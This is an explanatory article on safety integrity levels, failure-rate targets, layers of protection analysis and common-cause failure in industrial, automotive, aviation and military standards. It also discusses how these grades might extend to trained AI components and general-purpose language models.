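# Integrity levels, failure-rate targets and layered evidence in AI safety standards

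## Integrity levels and the two kinds of failure

An integrity level is a grade that engineers give to safety equipment according to the harm its failure could do. The grade sets how often the equipment may fail dangerously, how strictly its makers must develop it, or both. Standards for chemical plants, machinery, cars and aircraft all use some version of the idea. Standards bodies designed these grades for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line, and are still working out how far the grades can extend to AI components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

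### One safety function and its grade

A pressure vessel is a closed tank that holds gas or liquid under pressure. If the pressure rises too high, the tank bursts. A common safeguard consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and computer-based safety equipment. Its overview of the standard gives a sample requirement for such a vessel (IEC, 2022). When the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, the valve must open within two seconds, at "safety integrity level 2" and with a risk reduction of 150. In other plants, a shutdown valve protects the vessel by closing the feed pipe.

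The figure of 150 means that the valve must make ruptures 150 times rarer. Because the valve stands idle until the pressure rises, it must fail to open no more than about once in every 150 times it is needed. Level 2 covers reductions from a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

In this example, the stored pressure is the hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, including when it results from damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be. Opening the valve is a safety function, an action a system takes to prevent or limit a particular harm. A plant may also have a disc that bursts harmlessly at a set pressure, or an operator who watches a gauge and can stop the pump. Each of these measures is a layer because each can stop the hazard from causing harm.

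Every safety function needs two requirements, one for what it must do and one for how reliably it must do it. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 mm must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A hazard analysis determines those figures. How reliably the blade must stop depends on the risk. A failure might amputate a hand or only bruise it, and workers might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The guide assigns this function integrity level 2. The level applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake, so a supplier who advertises a "level 2 switch" is using the term loosely.

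### Random and systematic failure

The valve on the pressure vessel may fail to open because a part has worn out. Suppose an electric current holds the valve shut, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, cuts the current when the pressure reaches the limit. Each operation produces a small arc that erodes the relay's contacts. One day the contacts weld together, so the current keeps flowing and the valve stays shut. A manufacturer who runs a thousand relays until they break can estimate how many will fail per million operations. This is a random failure, a hardware failure that wear or chance damage causes at an unpredictable time but at a rate engineers can estimate from data.

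Adding a second relay to the same circuit helps a great deal because either one can cut the current. If each relay has a 1 in 100 chance of having welded by the time the plant needs it, and the two wear independently, the chance that both have welded is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Ron Bell of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, uses this multiplication to explain why duplicating less reliable parts yields high reliability.

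Now suppose that both relays are sound but the controller's program contains a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the exact timing of two tasks running at once. One task sets an "open the valve" flag when the pressure crosses the limit. The other runs a self-test every second. It copies all the controller's flags, adds the test result to the copy, and writes the copy back. If the pressure crosses the limit after the copy is made but before it is written back, the old copy overwrites the new flag and the valve stays shut. This gap may last only a few millionths of a second, so the controller could pass thousands of trials and then fail once, with no broken part to find afterwards.

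This is a systematic failure, though it would look like bad luck to the plant's staff. A systematic failure results from a flaw in specification, design, data or procedure, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. A second controller with the same program has the same flaw. If the two run in step on the same readings, both lose the flag. If their clocks differ slightly, one might keep it, but the designer has no failure data to multiply here, as they did for the relays.

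*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes a failure of this kind on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, so if a component burnt out in one, the other could carry on. But both units ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, which had different requirements. The software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and on this flight the number was larger. The standby unit shut down, and in the next 72-millisecond data cycle the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

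A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a shared design flaw or the loss of a shared power supply, defeats two or more layers, or two copies of the same equipment, at once. Bell calls systematic and common-cause failures the limiting factor on how much safety integrity a system can achieve. Designers can build the second channel with a different technology or programming language, but he doubts how far this helps with software, because most mistakes are in the specification that both channels share.

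IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough. But about two-thirds of the causes were present before the equipment entered service, and a second identical unit would probably have shared most of them.

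Some engineers think the distinction between random and systematic failures is too neat. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), a paper from a rail-signalling conference, has a section titled "Random Failures are Systematic". A welded relay does have a physical cause, but the distinction still matters in design because two relays wear out at different times, whereas a flaw in a program is in every copy from the first day.

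### The two things a level fixes

Because the two kinds of failure need different remedies, an integrity level sets two requirements. For random hardware failures, it sets a failure-rate target, the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failure per hour or per demand. Engineers can check a design against this target using data on the parts, the amount of duplication and the interval between inspections. For systematic failures, the level sets how thoroughly the makers must specify, review, test and document their work, and how independent the people who check it must be. On the pressure vessel, the failure-rate target applies to the sensor, the relays and the valve mechanism, while the development requirements apply mainly to the controller's program and its specification.

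Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, draws the arrangement as a bow tie. On the left, all the findings of the risk assessment narrow to a single grade, and on the right, that grade widens into a whole development process. He says the standard writers relied on their judgement to choose the methods for each grade. Following those methods faithfully does not guarantee that the product meets its target, and normally nobody could prove that it did.

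IEC 61508 nevertheless combines the two demands. The draft third edition of its first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The same sentence allows developers to claim that a safety function has met its numerical target, provided they have fulfilled all the standard's requirements.

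Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, objects that this link has no technical basis, and tests it on data from a 200,000-line program whose developers had followed a process for level 1, the lowest. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. From this he calculated a worst case of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, where level 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was somewhat pessimistic, but even his most generous figure, about 14,000 hours, is well below the requirement. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other measures limited the effects of a failure. This is a single case, though Bishop regards it as fairly typical of level 1 projects. It suggests that software developed with the strictness a level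 requires can still miss that level's failure-rate target by a wide margin, at least for large programs.

### SIL, ASIL and DAL

IEC 61508 and the standards for process plants, machinery and nuclear power that build on it use the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Makers of road vehicles use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A up to D and comes from ISO 26262, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The ASIL also addresses both systematic errors and random hardware failures, as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) sets out. Civil aviation uses the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, the strictest, to E, the least strict. A DAL sets only how strict development must be, while separate rules set the permitted failure probabilities.

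The grades do not translate directly into one another, and even the same label has meant different things. Redmill points to a 1996 British defence standard that defined the SIL purely as an indicator of protection against systematic failure. A 1994 British motor-industry guideline used integrity levels with verbal descriptions such as "very remote" instead of failure rates, because nobody could confidently measure such low rates for software.

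Integrity levels arose after computers began to be used in safety equipment. In the 1970s designers concentrated on random hardware failures, and they could estimate a system's reliability by combining the failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out, so it had no such failure rates to combine. During the 1980s companies increasingly gave safety functions to computers, often badly. The problems Bell lists are poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that did not match what was in the plant. In 1987 the HSE published guidelines for such systems. According to Bishop, these introduced a "level of safety integrity" in place of a numerical estimate because engineers thought they could not treat software failures probabilistically.

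An IEC working group then drafted an international standard for all industries, at first numbered IEC 1508. The IEC published it as IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. During this work, the levels were given failure rates, although they had originally been introduced to replace them. According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The changes listed there include a clarification of how the standard's scope treats artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

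### Components that learn from data

A programmer who wants a valve to open at 2.6 bar writes an instruction containing that number, and a reviewer can check the instruction against the specification. Engineers make a learned component differently. Suppose they want a camera system to stop a robot arm whenever a person comes near. They collect many thousands of images and label those that contain people. They choose a neural network, in effect a long formula with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which turns the pixels of an image into an answer. A training program runs the images through the formula, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the network, without anyone having written down what a person looks like.

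The data therefore take the place of the specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. It traces errors to gaps in the data, wrong labels, and the tendency of training to favour common cases over rare ones. Training can also pick up accidental regularities. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, so it would probably mistake a dog in the snow for a bear every time. All these flaws are in the component before it enters service, and they fit the definition of systematic failure.

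The errors can still look random, because two images that a person can hardly tell apart may produce different answers, and nobody can list in advance the images that will fail. The race condition similarly looked random because observers could not see the trigger. But with the same weights, settings and input, a network returns the same answer, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between machines, so a second copy receiving input from the same camera will repeat the mistake.

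A language model can give a harmless answer to a question once and a dangerous one the next time, because it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and usually picks one at random, a step called sampling. The model's weights and the input still determine the probabilities. Suppose a model answers dangerously 1% of the time on average. If every question carried the same 1% risk, two separately sampled answers to a question would both be dangerous only once in 10,000 times, as with the relays. If instead 1% of questions produce a dangerous answer every time, both answers will be dangerous 1% of the time, and sampling a second answer doesn't reduce the risk. Real models presumably lie somewhere between these extremes.

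The chips that run a network suffer random failures, and the old scheme works unchanged for them. The draft third edition of IEC's standard allows a SIL for hardware that runs any kind of AI software. For the software itself, the draft refers to three classes of AI technology. It covers class I outright and class II only together with additional requirements from another document, and it makes no such provision for class III.

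Manufacturers can estimate a relay's failure rate because they have watched many relays wear out. For software, a standard can instead require strict development, since reviewers can trace a program from its written specification to the finished code. A trained network does not wear out, and its specification is a collection of examples, so it is unclear what failure rate a SIL 2 grade would imply for the network, or exactly what its makers must have done strictly.

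## How a hazard is turned into a level and a failure-rate target

Engineers choose an integrity level before they design the equipment that has to meet it. They start from the harm a failure could do, so they cannot grade a neural network until they know what it will control. Process plants, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and the US military each have their own procedure, and these differ on whether to assign software a failure rate.

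### Plants and machinery: from tolerable risk to a SIL

Under IEC 61508, engineers first estimate the unprotected risk, which is the risk from the equipment, its ordinary control system and human error without any device whose purpose is safety. They then set a tolerable risk, which IEC defines as the risk people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. The required risk reduction is the unprotected frequency of harm divided by the tolerable frequency.

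IEC illustrates this with a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 cuts that to about one death every 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less severe.

The size of the reduction determines the SIL. For a function that is rarely needed, engineers work with the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when called on. The PFD is 1 divided by the risk reduction, so a reduction of 80 allows one failure in 80 demands, which falls in SIL 1. For a function that works all the time, they use dangerous failures per hour. Carrone gives both sets of bands:

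| SIL | Risk reduction | PFD (rarely needed functions) | Chance of dangerous failure per hour (continuous functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

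"Rarely" means no more than once a year, and at exactly once a year the two columns match. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a valve that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 100 million hours.

A speed limiter on a machine, by contrast, works continuously. If it fails, the machine can overspeed at once, even without a rare event such as a pressure rise. The equipment maker Omron, in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, therefore equates the hazard rate with the rate of dangerous failure, and engineers compare the tolerable rate directly with the hourly column.

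Choosing the wrong column can hide a serious problem. A function that fails on one demand in 1,000 looks acceptable in the PFD column. With one demand a day, however, it will fail about once in three years, which is too often even for SIL 1 in the hourly column.

### The pressure vessel worked through

Suppose that the pressure in the vessel would exceed its limit 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the tank would burst each time if nothing intervened. Suppose also that the owner and the regulator will tolerate a rupture frequency of 5 in 10 million a year. The frequency of ruptures is the frequency of overpressure multiplied by the PFD of the protection, so

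PFD ≤ 0.0000005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.000005.

The protection may fail on at most 5 in a million demands, which reduces the risk by a factor of 200,000. SIL 4, the strictest band, only goes down to 10 in a million, so the requirement is twice as strict as that limit.

No single function can meet this requirement. IEC sets the lower end of the SIL 4 band as the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for one safety-related system. One system may contain several channels, so adding a third relay or a second controller does not let the designer claim a lower probability. The limit is reasonable because at such low probabilities a design flaw shared by all the channels would dominate the result.

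The plant can divide the reduction among separate layers, or it can change the process so that overpressure happens less often. Halving the frequency to 0.05 a year would bring the requirement to exactly 10 in a million, the limit of SIL 4. But the plant can't just assume a better control system, because IEC 61508 also limits how dependable it may assume the ordinary controls are when it estimates the unprotected risk.

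### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

IEC 61508 also includes qualitative methods, which don't need frequencies. According to IEC, the choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances. Carmakers use a qualitative method throughout. Under part 3 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, they define the item (the system under analysis), list the driving situations in which it could cause harm, and then classify each hazardous event.

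*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) sets out the three scales. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, through S2, severe injuries that people will probably survive, to S3, where survival is uncertain. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs, and it runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or cannot avoid it at all.

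Lohn prints the full matrix of 36 combinations, and adding the three numbers gives each combination's level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Half of the combinations total less than 7 and get no ASIL, so they need only ordinary quality management.

A fault that makes a car steer sharply by itself at motorway speed might kill the occupants (S3). The car is often at that speed (E4), and the driver has no time to correct the steering (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so preventing the fault requires ASIL D. If the motor were too weak to overpower a normal driver's grip, controllability would improve to C2 and ASIL C would be enough. Lohn's other examples include inadvertent airbag deployment at D, failed brake lights at B, and the loss of both rear lights at A.

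### Aircraft: one severity class, two requirements

In civil aviation, severity alone sets the requirements. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, such as the loss of all flight controls, regardless of which part caused it. Each class has its own permitted probability and determines how strict development must be. Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, lists the development assurance level (DAL) letter for each class.

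| Failure condition | Typical effect | DAL | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | B | About 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possibly injuries | C | About 1 in 100,000 |
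| Minor | Slightly higher workload, some discomfort | D | About 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | No requirement |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a total accident rate among failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divides the one in 10 million equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. Because the 100 is a round number, the target is an engineering convention rather than a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

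A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with the calculation alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The manufacturer must also deal with mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can find these by exhaustive testing in simple systems, but complex systems have too many states to test. For complex systems, manufacturers use development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, checking and correcting, which they apply more strictly as the possible effects get worse.

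### Military systems: severity and the software's degree of control

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, has engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, they replace the probability with a control category, which describes how much the software can do before a person or another device can stop it.

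Severity has four classes. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, a marginal one could cause the loss of a working day, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that. The FAA's definition of "catastrophic" requires two possible deaths rather than one.

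Severity and control category together give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or tells an operator to act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
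| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody must act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the required level of rigour. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

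If the developers of index 1 software do not finish this work, the programme must record a high risk, even if nobody has found a fault. The programme's manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request to accept the risk.

The same code can get a different index depending on how it is used and what safeguards are in place. Suppose a program reads the pressure in the vessel, where a rupture could kill someone. If the program alone opens the valve and nobody could step in, it is in category 1 and gets index 1. If it shows an alarm that an operator must obey at once, it is in category 2 and still gets index 1. If there are several independent safeguards, the index is 2. If the display only gives the operator useful background information, the index is 3.

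### Which schemes give software a failure rate

IEC 61508 comes closest to setting a numerical failure-rate target for software. Its target covers the whole safety function, including any software in it. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the standard also accepts statistical evidence about how software has performed. For cars, Lohn lists approximate rates of one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D and one in 10 million for ASIL B and C, as a rough guide to the scale of the problem. In ISO 26262, such targets apply to random hardware failures.

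The military standard does not give software a failure rate. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and says it cannot be based on historical data. Most software is written for one application, so an earlier program's failure history is of little use in predicting how the next one will perform.

The industry body RTCA takes a similar position in DO-178C, its software standard for civil aviation. As Daniels and Tudor quote it, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". RTCA knew of many methods for predicting reliability from measures such as a program's structure or how quickly testers find defects, but it gave no guidance on them because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In its guide to DO-178C, Rapita Systems prints one in a billion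 next to level A. That figure is a limit on the aircraft's failure condition, but a reader could mistake it for the failure rate of level A software.

Supporters of software failure rates reply that a faulty program fails whenever it receives certain inputs, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so its failures in service still have a probability. Daniels and Tudor object that this probability need not stay constant. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. The example shows why a clean record can mislead, but it doesn't rule out failure rates. A rate can be meaningful if engineers measure it in conditions that closely match those in which the program will run.

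### A model without a fixed use

All of these procedures start from a description of what the equipment is for. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't supply one, because the same weights might draft a birthday invitation for one customer and calculate a drug dose for another. Severity could range from negligible to catastrophic, and exposure depends on products that customers have not yet designed. Lohn makes the related point that a single model may serve a wide range of applications, each with its own certification process.

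The developer could be cautious by assuming the worst use and applying the highest level to everything. This would defeat the purpose of grading, because writing invitations would require the same evidence as calculating doses. The exposure and the frequency of demands would also still be unknown, so nobody could calculate a failure-rate target.

Aircraft certification has a milder form of this problem. An evacuation can happen in so many ways that the FAA could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show that escape equipment meets the usual probability rules. The FAA therefore exempted that equipment from those rules and required particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator could likewise require certain safeguards for AI models without assigning a level. General-purpose models are a harder case because both their purpose and the circumstances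 of their use are open, whereas an escape slide has a known purpose.

How often a product uses the model matters as much as the purpose. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to make no more than one error in 1,000 hours, the limit for a minor failure condition in aviation. This calculation counts every wrong answer as a dangerous failure, which is often too harsh, because a camera that misses a person in one frame may detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. Still, an error rate per answer is little help in judging safety unless we also know how many answers the system gives in an hour and which errors cause harm.

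Controllability raises a different difficulty because it assumes a person can intervene. In a car with an attentive driver, many faults rate C1 or C2. Lohn expects some functions to move to higher ASILs as automation makes drivers less available. Under the matrix, a potentially fatal fault in a common driving situation moves from ASIL B to ASIL D if controllability worsens from C1 to C3.

A person supervising an AI agent that carries out hundreds of computer commands a minute has about as much control as a passenger. Errors in advice can be hard to control even when there is plenty of time. For example, a nurse who asks a model for a dose may not know enough to notice a wrong answer. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, but it requires manufacturers to check that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Developers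 could apply the same check to human oversight of AI, which would probably rule out some arrangements in which a person is nominally in charge.

The required risk reduction depends heavily on how much risk is tolerable, which is a social judgement in every industry. If the owner and regulator of the pressure vessel accepted 5 ruptures in 100,000 years instead of 5 in 10 million, the required reduction would fall from a factor of 200,000 to 2,000, and one SIL 3 function would be enough. IEC says the choice should be informed by regulators' guidance, the law, industry standards, expert advice, and discussion among the parties involved, with weight given to the views of those exposed to the hazard. For a chemical plant, these people are mostly workers and neighbours. A widely used AI model could harm people in many countries who never chose to use it and have no obvious forum in which to agree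 on a figure. Anyone who proposes a numerical risk limit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has to make this judgement on their behalf.

### A level for a function in a stated use

Defenders of integrity levels have a good reply to the problem of undefined use, which is that a model, like a switch, has no level of its own. IEC calls the SIL a property of a safety function. According to *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), an analysis of the hazards and risks determines each function's SIL.

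Engineers can assign a level to a function, such as stopping a robot arm before it touches a person, rather than to the neural network that helps perform it. They can work out the level from how hard the arm can hit, how often workers enter its area, and whether a worker could step away in time. The level applies to the whole chain of camera, network, controller and brake, and the network's designers have to show that it is good enough for this job in the factory's lighting. The same network may need no level if another factory uses it to count boxes.

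This reply works well for products with a narrow purpose, though the remaining engineering still isn't easy. Myklebust and colleagues expect that AI will rarely be part of a safety function. When it is, they would add steps that existing functional safety standards do not cover, including a separate analysis of the risks the AI introduces and monitoring for changes in its input data.

The reply also shifts work from the model's developer to the companies that build products with it. Each company has to analyse its own use, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model. Some harms also come from uses that nobody has specified, such as asking a general-purpose chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

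The developer could define its own safety function for such requests, for example "block requests for help with cyberattacks". Each such request would be a demand, and the share that got through would be the PFD. This fits the structure of IEC 61508, but the numbers would be much harder to obtain than for the vessel. The developer would have to estimate how many attacks would succeed because of the model's help. The PFD might also change because, unlike rising pressure in the vessel, a person whom the filter blocks can reword the request and try again.

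## How a target is divided among layers, and what that assumes about independence

The protection on the pressure vessel may fail on no more than 5 in a million demands, which is stricter than anyone may claim for a single safety system. Engineers therefore have to divide the target among several layers. They multiply the layers' failure probabilities to get the combined probability, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

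### Layers of protection analysis

Process engineers call this calculation layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They start with an initiating event, such as a jammed feed valve, and multiply its yearly frequency by the PFD of every layer that must fail before anyone is hurt:

frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

Suppose the vessel has a spring-loaded relief valve that fails on 1 in 100 demands. It also has a high-pressure alarm, and the operator fails to respond in time, or the alarm fails to sound, on 1 in 10. Overpressure occurs 0.1 times a year, so with these two layers the tank would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The tolerable frequency is 5 in 10 million a year. An automatic shutdown function has to make up the difference:

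PFD ≤ 0.0000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.005.

The shutdown function is allowed to fail on up to 5 in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 2, a fairly ordinary requirement. Without the two simple layers, which together reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, the function would have to meet a target stricter than SIL 4 covers.

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, describes the same sequence. The analyst takes the total risk reduction from the company's own risk standards, then compares it with what the various layers can achieve. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the method's spread to a 1997 workshop, which led to a handbook in 2001. Olivier Iddir, a risk engineer at Technip Energies, describes the results as orders of magnitude, because analysts generally use powers of ten instead of values specific to the plant. The 1 in 10 for the alarm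 is one such figure, and nobody has measured how this particular operator responds.

The example also treats every overpressure as the same event. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, notes that analysts can apply LOPA to each initiating event separately when several lead to the same accident. This can change the answer considerably. Suppose half of the overpressures occur because the ordinary control system fails, and that the same control system sounds the alarm. In those cases the alarm is already dead, so the analyst can't count it:

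- control system fails: 0.05 × 0.01 × PFD = 0.0005 × PFD
- other causes: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × PFD = 0.00005 × PFD

The two lines add up to 0.00055 × PFD. To keep this below 5 in 10 million, the shutdown function can fail on only about 9 in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3. The requirement changed because the analyst noticed that one layer depends on the thing it is supposed to guard against, not because any component became less reliable.

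### Dividing a grade instead of a number

Carmakers divide the letter grade itself, using a method that Part 9 of ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. Two independent elements, each developed to ASIL B, can together meet an ASIL D requirement. Engineers write each element's grade as B(D), meaning that the element follows the rules for B but serves a requirement rated D. They may also split D into C and A, or into D and ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, the grades of the parts always add up to the original.

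The standard requires each element to be able to meet the safety requirement by itself. For a car that might steer sharply at motorway speed, this could mean two controllers that can each cut power to the steering motor. Engineers must look for failures that could affect both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and two copies of the same software generally don't count as independent. The target for random hardware failures and the testing of the combined elements stay at the level for ASIL D, so the split mostly relaxes how strictly each element has to be developed.

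For example, a car has two headlights, so a maker can develop each to ASIL A and combine them to meet an ASIL B requirement, provided that no single fault, such as a blown fuse, puts out both.

Aircraft makers have a similar option under ARP4754, a development guideline from the standards body SAE International. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs DAL A. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent functions or items, the manufacturer may develop one to A and the other to at least C, or both to B. Their requirements and designs must both be independent, so that one misunderstanding is unlikely to affect both functions or items. The failure condition as a whole must still meet the limit of about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the single-fault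 rule as an example of required defence in depth, the use of several layers.

An equal split thus lowers the grade by two letters in a car and by one in an aircraft. Both rules are judgments about how much credit a second element deserves, not calculations. A letter does not measure how many design flaws remain in an element, so engineers have no probabilities to multiply.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

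Suppose the plant installs two shutdown channels. Either can close the feed valve's supply line, and each fails on 5 in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of demands, or 2.5 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel as well, such as a technician who miscalibrates both sensors on the same afternoon. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the PFD of one channel, the PFD of the pair is approximately

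βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 10%, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005. The independent part is 0.0045 × 0.0045, or about 0.00002. The pair fails on about 5 in 10,000 demands, roughly twenty times the rate from simple multiplication.

Nearly all of that total comes from the shared part, and adding channels does not reduce it. With three fully independent channels, the PFD would be about 1 in 8 million, but if the shared cause disables all three, it stays at about 5 in 10,000. The plant would do better to reduce β, perhaps by using separate cable routes and different technicians for the two sensors. That might lower β from 10% to 2%, and the pair would then fail on about 1.2 in 10,000 demands. Carrone says that common causes usually dominate the failures of redundant systems, and that channels built from different components are less vulnerable to them.

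Shared failures are rare, so a plant seldom has enough data to measure β. Part 6 of IEC 61508 instead offers a scoring method based on engineers' answers to questions about separation, diversity and maintenance. The scores give values of roughly 1% to 10% for hardware failures in sensors and valves. But if both channels run the same program in step on the same readings, β for a flaw in that program is effectively 100%, as it was for the two units on Ariane 5.

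Layers that look different can also share a part. Suppose the vessel's alarm and shutdown function both read one pressure sensor, which fails on 2 in 1,000 demands, and that their PFDs of 1 in 10 and 5 in 1,000 already include these failures. Multiplying the two PFDs gives a joint failure on 5 in 10,000 demands. But sensor failure alone disables both layers on 20 in 10,000, and other combinations of failures bring the total to about 23. The vessel would rupture more than four times as often as the owner and regulator agreed to tolerate, although every figure in the original LOPA was correct.

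### Programs written separately that fail together

Copies of a program share its flaws, so one remedy is to have different people write separate versions. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplication works well, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA experiment, cautions that a similar conclusion "is not immediate for software".

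In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs that imitated real use. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence with high confidence.

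Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Suppose this happens on a fraction P of inputs, and that two programs contain unrelated errors with internal rates a and b. Their visible failure rates are aP and bP, so if they failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of abP². The actual rate is abP, which is 1/P times higher. If P is 5%, the programs fail together twenty times as often as independence would imply, even though they share no mistake. Bishop therefore considers the launch task something of a worst case for this effect.

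Shared mistakes still occurred in tasks where errors were unlikely to be hidden in this way. In the NASA experiment, 20 teams wrote programs for an aircraft's inertial sensors, and several misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly identical ways. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate only by a factor of four compared with a single program. In a German experiment on reactor protection, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing removed ordinary programming slips more effectively than misunderstandings.

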